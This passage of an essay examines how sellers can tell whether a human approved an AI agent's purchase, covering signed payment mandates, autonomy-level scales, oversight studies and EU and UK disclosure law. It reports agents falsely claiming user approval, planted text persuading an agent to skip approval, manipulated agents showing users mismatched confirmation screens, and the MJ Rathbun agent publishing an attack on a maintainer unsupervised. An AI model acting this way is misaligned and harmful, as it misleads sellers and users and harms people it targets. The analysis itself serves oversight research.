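
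The difference could also matter in court, because apparent authority under the American rules rests on the principal's own words or actions. A mandate signed with the homeowner's key is fairly direct evidence of something she did. If the provider signed it instead, the mandate is the provider's account of what she did, and the firm would probably need the provider's records as well.

Provider signatures also favour large companies. A heating firm cannot investigate every company that offers an agent, so it would probably adopt its payment company's list of trusted providers. A new provider would then have to get onto such lists before its agents could buy anything this way.

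### Mastercard's version and actual use

In March 2026, Mastercard introduced Verifiable Intent, a related format that it developed with Google and designed to work with AP2. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), the project's description of a first draft, has the same two modes under different names. In "immediate" mode, the user confirms the final purchase, such as "Buy these 3 tennis balls for $5.99", and the agent only forwards it. In "autonomous" mode, the user makes a broader request, such as a racket and some balls for less than $300 from a named shop, and the agent chooses the items.

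Under the draft, a user's signature on an exact purchase lasts about 15 minutes, while a user's signature on limits lasts between 24 hours and 30 days. When the agent later makes a purchase within those limits, its own signature lasts about five minutes. The heating firm could therefore receive an order that the agent has just signed under limits the homeowner confirmed four weeks ago, before her father offered her his old boiler.

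In *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, Fourez (2026), Mastercard's chief digital officer, writes that the format lets sellers fulfil an order confidently if the customer approved the exact shopping cart, and judge whether to ask for further confirmation if the purchase was more autonomous. This supports telling sellers which kind of approval they have, because a seller told only that a purchase was "approved" has no basis for that judgement.

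Neither format is a finished standard. On 28 April 2026 the FIDO Alliance announced that it would develop standards for purchases by agents, in a group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa. Google donated AP2 and Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*. The group will evaluate both and develop them further, so the details could still change.

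Actual use is harder to measure. Mastercard reports live agent payments with more than a dozen banks and payment companies in Latin America and the Caribbean, all in controlled environments. In Europe, it made a live agent payment with the bank ING and the payment company Worldline. It is also working with partners in Australia and New Zealand on agents that order from a business's approved suppliers. Such orders resemble the boiler order more than most consumer shopping does. Pulse 2.0's *Mastercard Launches Agent Connect And Expands Agent Suite For Merchants* reports that Mastercard's payment system for agents now uses Verifiable Intent.

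These payments show that agents can pay through the card system, but not how often sellers receive a signed mandate or which kind they receive. AP2's own sample programs use mock payment companies, and its documentation still describes purchases that users fully delegate to agents as coming "in the near future".

Sellers generally lack this information. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reported in October that sellers, card issuers and networks do not routinely exchange what a consumer authorised an agent to do. EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for chip cards, is developing services that would let them register and retrieve this authorisation before, during and after a payment. Demand may be modest for now, as PYMNTS found that 56% of consumers would let an agent search and compare products, but only 37% would let one authorise a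 payment.

### An agent's word that its user agreed

The heating firm will probably ask by email whether the customer has agreed to the order and get the reply "Yes, she has approved it," without receiving a mandate.

Such a reply can be wrong without intent to deceive. The homeowner may have answered "looks good" to a comparison of three boilers, and the agent may have taken this as permission to buy the first. She may have approved the order before the firm added 300 euros for a new flue. An attacker may have planted text to convince the agent that approval was no longer necessary. Agents have also made false statements about their own actions in documented cases. Even a true reply may refer only to the limits she set, rather than to her approval of this order.

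The agent writes its reply the same way it writes the rest of its email, and the firm has nothing to check the reply against. A mandate is harder to invent because it needs the homeowner's signature, and an agent that wrongly believes she has agreed still does not hold the key that signs for her. Under UCP, once the seller's system and the agent's platform have agreed to use mandates, the seller must reject an order that arrives without one, even if the agent says the buyer approved it.

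An agent's statement that its user approved an action deserves less weight the more often agents claim approval they do not have. Researchers could measure this by giving an agent a purchase to arrange and varying whether its user confirms the exact order, sets limits or never replies. A simulated seller would then ask whether the user has agreed, and in some runs would add pressure, for example by threatening to release the fitter's appointment in ten minutes. The researchers would record how often the agent claims approval when its user never replied, and how often it mentions that the user approved only limits. A firm would need these figures for the particular agent that writes to it, since products may differ a great deal.

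Without them, the firm can treat the sentence as a reason to continue the conversation and look for stronger evidence before it spends money. A deposit that the homeowner has to confirm with her bank would help, because it is evidence from outside the agent. So would a phone call to a number the firm found independently.

### Misleading screens and unread orders

A valid signature from the homeowner's key proves that the key signed a particular record. AP2's specification also treats verified mandates as evidence of what the user saw. That inference is reasonable if the screen worked properly, but the signature cannot prove that it did.

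In one of AP2's own examples, an agent sends a wallet a request to buy a rabbit for 150 dollars. The request contains the text for the confirmation screen and the mandates for the user to sign. The two match in the example, but the agent builds the whole request, so a manipulated agent could describe one purchase in the text and another in the mandates. AP2 requires the trusted surface to display the content of the mandates, but a careless wallet could display the text as it arrived, without comparing it to the mandates. The signature covers both parts, so an investigator could find the mismatch later, but the checks that AP2 prescribes for the seller do not mention the displayed text.

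A person may also approve one product by name while the agent orders another. An open checkout mandate lists each acceptable item with a number and a title. The homeowner reads the title, but the seller's software compares only the number. If the title describes a boiler for a large house and the number belongs to a smaller boiler, the order passes every check. Verifiable Intent has a similar gap because it treats product names, brands and sizes as background information and enforces only limits such as the amount and the seller.

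The homeowner may also confirm an accurate screen without reading it, especially if her agent sends her many such requests. The firm cannot see how long she looked. Courts generally hold people to what they sign even if they didn't read it, with exceptions for fraud and some unfair terms. The same approach makes sense here, because she had the information in front of her and the firm had no way to make her read it. The firm should therefore be able to treat the order as approved.

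If the screen was misleading, careful reading would not have helped the homeowner. The firm is not at fault either, if it checked the mandate properly. The company that ran the screen was in the best position to prevent the error and should normally bear the loss. Neither format settles who is liable. AP2 is meant to give payment networks the evidence to decide who is accountable, and Verifiable Intent does not cover dispute resolution. If the agent's provider ran the screen and signed for the homeowner, it would also be the main source of evidence about what she saw, despite having the most to lose.

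## How closely people supervise it: levels of autonomy

A signed mandate can prove to the heating firm that the homeowner confirmed the boiler order on Monday evening. Her agent may then write to the firm for another week about the flue, the date and the old boiler. She is supervising it if she reads the messages as they go back and forth and is ready to step in, but the mandate doesn't show whether she does.

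People can approve an agent's actions without supervising it, and vice versa. The homeowner might confirm the order and then forget about it. Or she might let the agent order anything within her limit, but read every message as it goes out and step in when the agent accepts the wrong flue. The firm is probably safer in the second case, even though she never approved anything.

Researchers often express supervision as an autonomy level, a grade for how much an agent does without human involvement. A single number would fit at the top of an email, next to the label disclosing that an AI wrote it, but it would help the firm only if it described how this customer runs this agent.

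### What an agent can do alone and what it may do alone

Such grades are much older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. The levels for self-driving cars came later. Both the ARC framework and the AI Agent Index grade AI agents on the scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025).

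Feng and colleagues define autonomy as how far an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and separate this from capability. A developer could use the same model and tools to build an agent that orders boilers alone or one that asks before every step. An agent that can use only a calculator may still have high autonomy if it runs in the background all day and nobody checks on it.

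Users then change the level of supervision the developer designed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) treats autonomy as a property of each deployment, shaped by the model, the product and the user. For example, two homeowners with the same app supervise their agents differently if one has switched off notifications.

Anthropic also found signs that people give agents less freedom than the models could handle. It measured how long Claude Code, its coding agent, works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The typical stretch lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was steady across model releases, so users' increasing trust probably explains part of it.

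### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues name their levels after the user's role and illustrate them with a research report on the economic effects of generative AI. The table applies the levels to the boiler.

| Level | User's role | What happens with the boiler |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The homeowner searches for boilers herself, and the agent summarises an offer when she asks |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the work, and she can rewrite the agent's emails or take over at any point |
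| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks what she prefers, such as a quieter model; she can request changes |
| 4 | Approver | The agent picks the boiler and the firm, and turns to her only when it is stuck or needs her consent |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything; she can read its activity log or switch it off |

The levels describe the controls an agent offers, whether or not anybody uses them. A homeowner who reads the log every hour and one who never opens it both have a level 5 agent.

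In this scheme the user may also be another AI. If the homeowner's assistant hands the order to a specialised purchasing agent, the assistant becomes that agent's user and could approve its actions. A firm that read "level 4: the user approves important actions" would naturally assume the user was a person.

### Certificates for a maximum level

Feng and colleagues suggest that independent bodies issue "autonomy certificates". A certificate would set the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate, given its model, tools and environment. The issuer could be a government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute, a non-profit such as METR, which tests AI systems, or a company. Other developers and their agents could read the certificate before working with the agent.

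To get a certificate, a developer would give the issuer a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument, backed by evidence, that the agent behaves at a certain level of autonomy and no higher. The issuer would run its own private tests and then either grant the certificate or ask for changes. The developer would have to renew the certificate after adding a tool or moving the agent to a new environment.

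Feng and colleagues also sketch a way to find an agent's level. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone and counts as level 5 if it reaches a chosen success rate. If it falls short, a standby user gives approvals, as at level 4, then advice, as at level 3, and so on until the agent succeeds. The least help it needs to succeed determines its level.

This test could confuse autonomy with competence, which Feng and colleagues want to keep separate. Suppose an agent chooses the wrong boiler half the time and orders it without asking anyone. It would fail the test when working alone but might pass with a standby user checking its choices, so it could receive a lower autonomy level than a more competent agent. When a customer used it, it would still order the wrong boiler without asking. An issuer would therefore need to test separately whether the agent stops and waits for its user.

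Even a sound certificate would give only the agent's maximum level of autonomy. At level 4, users can decide beforehand which actions need their approval, and the homeowner may have exempted any boiler under 4,500 euros. The firm would learn that the agent can ask her, but not whether it did. A level 1 certificate would be more informative, because a level 1 agent acts only when its user tells it to. But an agent that handled the whole purchase for her would not be at level 1.

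### The same agent on different scales

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), from the policy research group Interface, uses five levels to help decide who is liable when an agent causes harm. It borrows the idea from British law on self-driving cars, which moves responsibility from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer while the car drives itself. Similarly, users would be responsible for agents they largely control, and developers would be increasingly responsible for agents that users cannot control. The paper is unclear about where this shift starts. Its summary puts the start at level 3, but its main text keeps users in charge through level 3 and puts the shift at level 4.

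Interface's levels also combine how broad the agent's tasks are, who decides when and how it acts, and how much of the outside world it can reach, so an agent that has full access to the web but asks before every payment is hard to place. If liability depended on the level, people would also have a reason to misreport it. For example, a homeowner who wanted to avoid a bill would prefer to report a high level, while her provider would prefer to report a low one.

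The AI Agent Index, by Staufer and colleagues including Kevin Feng, grades real products on Feng's scale, and the grades cover wide ranges. Chat assistants were at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at 4 to 5. Business platforms were at levels 1 to 2 while a customer set up an agent, and often at 3 to 5 once the agent was running. ChatGPT Agent alone covers levels 2 to 4, so a firm that knew it had sent the order would know only that the customer was a collaborator, a consultant or an approver.

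Even the names of the levels can mislead. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several scales, including one where level 2 is "AI as a consultant", meaning the AI gives advice when a person asks for it. On Feng's scale, the user is the consultant, at level 3.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) grades agents by the effects they are allowed to have on the world. An A0 agent only observes. An A1 agent may analyse and recommend, an A2 agent may act after human approval or an equivalent outside confirmation, and an A3 agent may act alone within set limits. An A4 agent may also delegate limited powers to other agents. The boiler agent changes level on both scales during a single purchase.

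| Stage of the purchase | Feng's scale | A0 to A4 |
|---|---|---|
| It compares forty offers overnight, while the homeowner can only watch or stop it | 5 | A1 |
| It asks her to confirm the order and then sends it | 4 | A2 |
| It accepts a dearer flue within her limit without asking | 4, if it would still ask about larger changes | A3 |
| It hires another agent to have the old boiler collected | No separate level | A4 |

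When the agent stops searching and places the order, its autonomy falls on Feng's scale because it involves its user more, but rises on the scale from A0 to A4 because it can now spend her money. The heating firm cares about orders, not searches, so the A0 to A4 scale suits it better. Even on that scale, "A2" would not prove that a person had approved the order, since another kind of confirmation is enough.

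### How well people check agents' work

An accurate level would show that a person had the chance to supervise. Several recent studies measured what people do with that chance.

Claude Code traditionally asked its users for permission before it ran commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the high approval rate does not prove that users were careless. When Claude Code presented whole plans, users rejected 39% of them, so they do object when they have something substantial to judge.

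Anthropic then ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment, knowing they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more other requests. Anthropic's automated checker, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

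Anthropic published these numbers to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with the checker. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, and people protecting their own projects may be more careful. But this does not easily explain the decline over a session, since the testers had equally little to lose at the start. Willison agrees that constant confirmation does not make people behave safely, but notes that the checker still missed 11% of the commands.

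In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps. Many actions will therefore go ahead without a person's approval, which may make some of them safer. A seller who treats "no human approved this step" as a warning could prefer human approval even where it is the weaker check.

As users gain experience, they seem to shift from approving actions to supervising the agent. In its February study, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic reads this as a sign of active monitoring, though experienced users may just give it harder tasks.

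The same study covered nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. A human seemed to be involved in 73% of them. The true share is probably lower, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes wrongly labeled them as involving a human. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible, and Anthropic gives the example of an email to a customer. The boiler order is much more like these actions than like the software work that made up nearly half of the sample, so we can infer little about it from the 73% average.

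People also miss mistakes when they do look. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 participants complete programming tasks with a coding agent, which sometimes delivered correct code, sometimes code with a fault that made the checks fail, and sometimes code with a hidden fault that passed them. The researchers recorded where participants looked, what they clicked and how their bodies reacted. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden faults while feeling very confident, because they ran only general checks or misread the evidence.

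A boiler that is too small for the house is a hidden fault of this kind, because nothing fails until winter. The homeowner would probably notice a missing price much sooner.

Better displays may not solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. A new interface that showed what the task required and what the agent had assumed helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. The firm would therefore gain little from asking the homeowner whether she was sure that her agent had got everything right.

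The number of decisions matters too. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls it "oversight saturation" when agents produce more work than people can review. Reviewers come to trust the output too much, and repeated requests wear them down until they approve without thinking. Systems also differ in how much review they need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems that were almost equally accurate on their own. To reach the same reliability, one needed a human review rate of 39.2% and the other 29.6%.

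Some supervision happens before the agent starts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. Besides watching agents live and reviewing their work afterwards, the developers set rules in advance and planned tasks with the agent. They aimed for efficient oversight and accepted that it would be imperfect. A spending limit and a short list of suitable boilers may give the homeowner more control than a week of messages she only half reads, but the limit would not change her agent's level on Feng's scale.

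### When a promise of oversight does harm

Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies ask of them, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong and overriding it. But he argues that the promise of oversight makes officials and the public more comfortable with the algorithm, which helps a flawed system gain acceptance without fixing its flaws. Green would require an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the algorithm is suitable and that evidence supports the kind of oversight it proposes.

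The boiler email could have the same effect on a small scale. If it included the sentence "a human supervises this agent", the firm might skip a phone call it would otherwise make. If the homeowner then caught as few mistakes as Anthropic's testers did, the firm would have been better off without that sentence.

One reply to Green is that oversight works under some conditions. People noticed visible failures and turned down plans, so they can probably supervise well if they face few decisions and get clear evidence. Green can accept this, because he asks for proof that a particular kind of oversight works. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) replies instead that people have to be involved while the agent works, because nobody can test every sequence of actions in advance and checking the results afterwards misses errors. That is a good reason to want supervision, but it does not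 show that people can provide it. Green's argument is therefore strong against a bare assurance of oversight, but much weaker against a specific check with a record of catching mistakes.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how a person supervising a machine can be blamed for an accident they had little control over. She calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver, because taking the blame protects the technology's reputation. Her cases include the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Public accounts of both focused on the operators' errors, although the machines had given them confusing information at a critical moment.

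A line naming the homeowner as supervisor could put her in this position. If a software fault led to the wrong boiler, the provider could point to her tap on "confirm" and to the email naming her as supervisor.

Interface's paper does not discuss Elish, but it contains a reply to her. If less control always meant less liability, people could choose the most autonomous agent available, ignore it and avoid liability. Interface therefore wants users to keep some responsibility, at least for choosing an agent and overseeing it with reasonable care. Owing money also does not imply blame, since the homeowner can owe the firm the price of a boiler without having been careless. Elish's warning then applies mainly to any later dispute between the homeowner and the provider, where a record of what the homeowner could see and change would protect her better than being called the supervisor.

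### The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on the Matplotlib maintainer Scott Shambaugh. Longterm Wiki dates the agent's GitHub account to 31 January and its code contribution to 10 February. Shambaugh closed the contribution because the agent's website identified it as an AI, and he had reserved the task for human newcomers. Matplotlib also requires a human in the loop for new code.

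The operator later described his supervision in an anonymous statement that Shambaugh reproduced. He had the agent set up scheduled reminders so that it would find projects, write code and answer comments by itself. It also kept a blog so that he could read about its work without getting messages. When it told him about a comment, he usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". He says he neither ordered the agent's post nor read it in advance. When the agent reported the angry reactions to the post, he told it to "act more professional".

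By this account, the operator could have supervised the agent. It reported to him, and he could send it instructions or shut it down, but he chose to do very little. Reporting comments and being able to take directions are some features of level 3 or 4, though his replies pushed the agent close to level 5. A certificate based on the software's design could not have shown how little he supervised it.

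Nobody seems to have watched the agent's standing instructions closely either. The agent could edit the file that contained them, and the operator did not know when lines such as "Don't stand down" were added. The file included an instruction to tell the user about any changes, but a person who answers "dont ask me" may not read such a notice.

Outsiders had much less information. Shambaugh knew that the agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software for personal AI agents. He thought that either a human had prompted the attack or it had resulted from the agent's instructions without anyone asking for it. On 12 February, Willison (2026) judged the agent "autonomous enough" to answer the rejection with a blog post, but he was also working from public traces.

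A reader then showed Shambaugh how to chart the agent's activity on GitHub. The agent had worked at regular intervals for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. Shambaugh took this as good evidence that the agent was running by itself. But a single typed instruction in the seventh hour would have left the same pattern, and he still considered it unclear whether the operator had directed the attack.

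After the operator came forward, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had written the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator had directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human had posed as an AI. The speed and style of the posts supported the first explanation, as did the agent's later apology and the fact that it attacked nobody else. But the operator was anonymous, had reason to play down his part and could have invented his whole account. Even with public activity data, expert help and a confession, Shambaugh still saw a one-in-four chance that the confession was false.

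Shambaugh thinks the exact degree of autonomy matters little to the rest of us, because either explanation means that anyone can now produce untraceable personal attacks with little effort. He wants rules that link agents to their operators. He is right that the degree of autonomy matters little to a victim who needs somebody to take down a post. It matters more for blame and prevention, because an operator who ordered an attack has done something different from one who left his agent unsupervised.

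A stated autonomy level would not have settled this, because an operator who had ordered the attack would have had the strongest reason to write "level 5, no human involvement". A timestamped record of the operator's messages to the agent could have settled it if someone else had kept the record. However, he had switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent did.

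### What the firm could use instead of a level

A number from 1 to 5 is useful to somebody choosing a product who wants to know roughly how often an agent will ask for help. It can also be useful to a seller, because there is no point in asking an agent to check with its user if it really is at level 5. Beyond that, the heating firm cannot rely on a level, because the level may change between two emails and the firm cannot see how the homeowner uses her controls. More specific facts would help the firm decide what to do.

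| What the agent could tell the firm | What the firm could do | How far the firm could trust it |
|---|---|---|
| "I ask the customer before I accept a different model or a higher price" | Treat a change as unconfirmed until she has answered | Well, if someone has tested this agent's behaviour |
| "The customer last opened my messages on Tuesday at 08:10" | Contact her if she has not looked for days | Fairly well, if the provider's records confirm it; opening a message is not the same as checking it |
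| "The customer can stop this order until noon on Thursday" | Wait until then before it buys parts | Well, if the firm itself sets the deadline |
| "You can reach the customer on this number" | Call before it removes the old boiler | Well, if the firm tries the number first |

The telephone number is the simplest item in the table and probably the most valuable. The firm needs no scale, certificate or software to use it. Before spending any money, the firm can call and find out whether a person who knows about the boiler answers.

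## Where a person's part in a decision already has to be disclosed

No law requires the agent to tell the heating firm whether the homeowner approved the boiler order. But in lending, publishing, share trading and a few other fields, disclosure requirements already depend on what a human did.

| Field | When somebody must disclose | Who learns it | What counts as a person's part |
|---|---|---|---|
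| Serious decisions about people, such as on credit | When software decides without meaningful human involvement | The person affected | Somebody could change the result and actually considered it |
| AI-written text on public matters | When nobody reviewed it, or nobody holds editorial responsibility | Readers | Somebody checked the substance, including the facts |
| Trades in shares and other securities | After every reportable trade | The regulator | The firm names the person or algorithm responsible |
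| Self-driving cars with marker lamps | While the car drives itself | Everyone nearby | A human is driving |
| Code for the Linux kernel | With every contribution | Maintainers and the public | A named person vouches for the code |

### Decisions that software takes about people

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A typical example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents.

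Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require an organisation that makes significant decisions about people solely by automated means to tell them so, outline how the process works and explain what the consequences may be. People can also ask for this information later under Article 15. These duties do not apply if a human really makes the decision.

These rules do little for the heating firm, because the GDPR doesn't apply to what a private person does for her own household and doesn't protect companies. It does more for the homeowner. If the firm's software refused to let her pay in instalments and nobody at the firm looked at her application, the firm would probably have to tell her that the decision was automated. A property company might owe the same information to a self-employed fitter if its AI agent removed him from a list of approved suppliers and he lost most of his income.

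An organisation can avoid these duties by giving a human the final say, so courts have had to decide how much that say counts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked the German credit agency SCHUFA about her score, which estimates how likely a person is to repay. SCHUFA gave her the score and a rough outline of its method, and argued that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-634/21 that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice wanted to close a gap in protection that would have let the agency say it had decided nothing, while the lender could not explain the score.

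In February 2025, in case C-203/22, the Court ruled on what the explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company had used her data to reach the result. Telling her how different data would have changed the outcome might be enough, but giving her a complex formula would not. If the company claims that the details are trade secrets, it must give them to the court or data protection authority, which weighs the two sides' interests.

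Both rulings contain ideas that would work for agents. SCHUFA focuses on the software's influence on a decision rather than on who gave the final approval. Suppose the property company's agent recommends which fitters to drop, and a manager accepts every recommendation. The ruling concerned two separate organisations, but its reasoning suggests that the agent may be taking the decisions. The acceptance rate alone would not prove this, because the manager may have considered each case and agreed. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling offers a way to check a disputed claim about human involvement without publishing the records behind it.

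The European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in November 2025 as part of a "digital omnibus" on data rules, separate from the one amending the AI Act. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the proposal would abandon the general ban on fully automated decisions, and the digital rights group EDRi (2026) made a similar criticism. According to the Council of the EU's April explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a compromise text among the member states kept the ban and its limited exceptions. The text would clarify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October but still have to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), and the existing rules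 apply until the two sides agree.

### The British test of meaningful involvement

On 5 February 2026, the UK replaced the general ban in its version of Article 22 with permission subject to safeguards, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. If such a decision is significant, the organisation must inform the person, let them respond and contest it, and have a human look at it if they ask. A government minister can define by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement.

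The same Act has a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Under that test, a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. If the homeowner's agent gave her three hours to object to an order and she never saw the message, she would have had an opportunity to influence the order but no meaningful involvement in it, so the order would be classified differently under the two tests.

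*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, draft guidance published in March 2026 by the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, explains the stricter test. The reviewer should look at the decision while it can still change, have the authority to change it, understand the system and its limits, and take the relevant information into account. This applies to every decision, so spot checks are not enough. Building the system doesn't count as involvement, because it happens long before any particular decision. The organisation should also keep a record of what the reviewer did.

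The ICO also treats some automatic results as human decisions. If a business decides which payment cards it accepts and software then rejects the others, the business made the decision and the software only applied it. This distinction helps to sort the instructions a customer might give an agent. A homeowner who writes "order this model from this firm if the price falls below 4,000 euros" has chosen the boiler herself, while one who writes "find something suitable for up to 4,500" has left the choice to the agent. An agent could describe both as orders within limits the customer had approved.

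Organisations often overestimate how much their staff are involved in automated decisions. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* examined how employers use automated recruitment tools. Most employers thought their tools only supported human decisions, because hiring managers reviewed the scores and selected candidates by hand, but the evidence suggested otherwise. In one case study, a tool marked candidates red, amber or green. The manager had been trained to review every score, but concentrated on the green candidates and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considered these rejections solely automated, even though the manager had clicked the button.

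So one recruitment process can contain both kinds of decision. A human reviews the decision to accept one candidate but not the decision to reject another, though the employer might describe the process to both in the same words. The claim "our customers review their agents' orders" has the same weakness, because it may be true of most orders but false of the one the heating firm received. The ICO's solution is to judge each decision separately, which also works well for agents.

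Unlike a heating firm, the regulator could ask employers for evidence. A rejected candidate sees only the rejection. If the employer wrongly believes that a human decided, it won't send the notice, and the candidate has no obvious reason to suspect that one was due.

### A duty that human involvement does not remove

Articles 26(11) and 86 of the AI Act avoid part of this problem. They cover AI systems used for listed high-risk purposes, such as recruitment, credit scoring and access to public benefits. Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people that such a system is being used on them, even if it only assists a human who makes the decision. An employer would therefore have to tell the red candidates about the tool whether or not the manager had read their answers.

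Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on such a system's output and the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. This is probably the closest EU law comes to requiring deployers to explain how a human and an AI divided a decision between them.

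The list does not include buying a boiler, and a private homeowner is not a deployer, so neither article helps the heating firm. The duty to inform is also still untested. In May 2026 the EU institutions agreed to set fixed application dates for Article 26(11), and the date for the uses on this list is December 2027 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*). But the approach would suit agents, because a company must disclose the AI's role in every case and gains nothing by exaggerating the human's part.

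### Texts that an editor has reviewed

Under Article 50(4) of the AI Act, deployers must label text that an AI has generated or altered if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. They do not have to label it if somebody holds editorial responsibility for publishing it and either a human has reviewed it or an editor has exercised control over it.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which also interpret Article 50(1), describe review as a deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. The reviewer must at least check the facts. Editorial control requires someone to have and use the authority to approve, change or reject the text. It is not enough to correct the grammar, have an editorial policy, let a second AI check the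 first or approve a text without engaging with its content.

If an AI makes substantive changes after the editor approves a text, the exception no longer applies and the text needs a label. The same rule would be useful for agents. If the homeowner confirms an order and her agent then accepts a different flue, her approval should not cover the changed order.

The demand for professional judgement applies less well to the homeowner. An editor should be able to tell whether an article on public health is accurate, but the homeowner hires a heating firm because she can't judge which boiler suits her house. She can check the address, the price and whether she wants the work done. A firm that learns of her approval should rely on it for these points but decide for itself what size of boiler she needs.

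Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. The European Commission wants the name and contact details of the responsible person, company or function to be easy to find, for example on the publisher's website. Readers can then find out who is responsible for an article, though not how it was produced. The exception for emails that a human has properly reviewed and sent has no similar requirement to identify who is responsible.

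Article 50(4) would not apply to the boiler order because private correspondence is not published text. MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh was published, and the treatment of AI contributions to widely used software is arguably a matter of public interest. The operator said no human had reviewed the post. But he seems to have run the agent as a hobby, so a European in his position would probably not have been a deployer or had to label the post.

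The duty began in August 2026, so there is little enforcement to learn from. An earlier case shows how much the quality of the review matters. In February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica withdrew an article about the Shambaugh affair because it contained quotations that an AI had made up. The site had editors and took responsibility for the article, but nobody had caught the quotations. A proper fact-check would have included asking Shambaugh whether he had said them.

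### Who or what took a trading decision

EU securities rules require investment firms to report their trades to the regulator by the end of the next working day. Since 2018, each report has had separate entries for the investment decision and its execution. If someone within the firm made the investment decision, the firm gives a code for that person. If an algorithm made it, the firm gives a code that it uses only for that algorithm. When a person and an algorithm both take part in executing a trade, the firm names whichever was primarily responsible, using criteria it set beforehand.

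The trading venue receives similar information with the orders, but the other party to the trade does not. Buyers on an exchange usually don't know who is selling. They can accept this because a clearing house normally stands between the two sides and completes the trade if one of them fails to pay. The heating firm has no clearing house to protect it if the homeowner sends the fitter away, and it doesn't help the firm that a regulator could look up who ordered the boiler.

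The two entries would still be a good model for an agent's records. One would record who chose the boiler and the other who placed the order. If the homeowner picks the boiler and her agent emails the order, the first entry would name her and the second her agent, whereas "ordered by an AI agent" would hide her choice. Because the trading entries are made for every trade, an investigator doesn't have to reconstruct them from memory.

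A correct record can still mislead readers about what the person intended. In May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell shares worth 58 million dollars and entered an order for 444 billion by mistake. According to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, the bank's controls blocked part of the order, and the rest went to an algorithm meant to sell the shares over the day. It sold 1.4 billion dollars' worth before the trader cancelled the order. The trader had been able to dismiss a warning without reading all of it. British regulators fined the bank 61.6 million pounds in 2024. A record that named the trader for the decision and the algorithm for the execution would have been accurate, but readers could not have told from it that the trader wanted to sell only 58 million dollars' worth.

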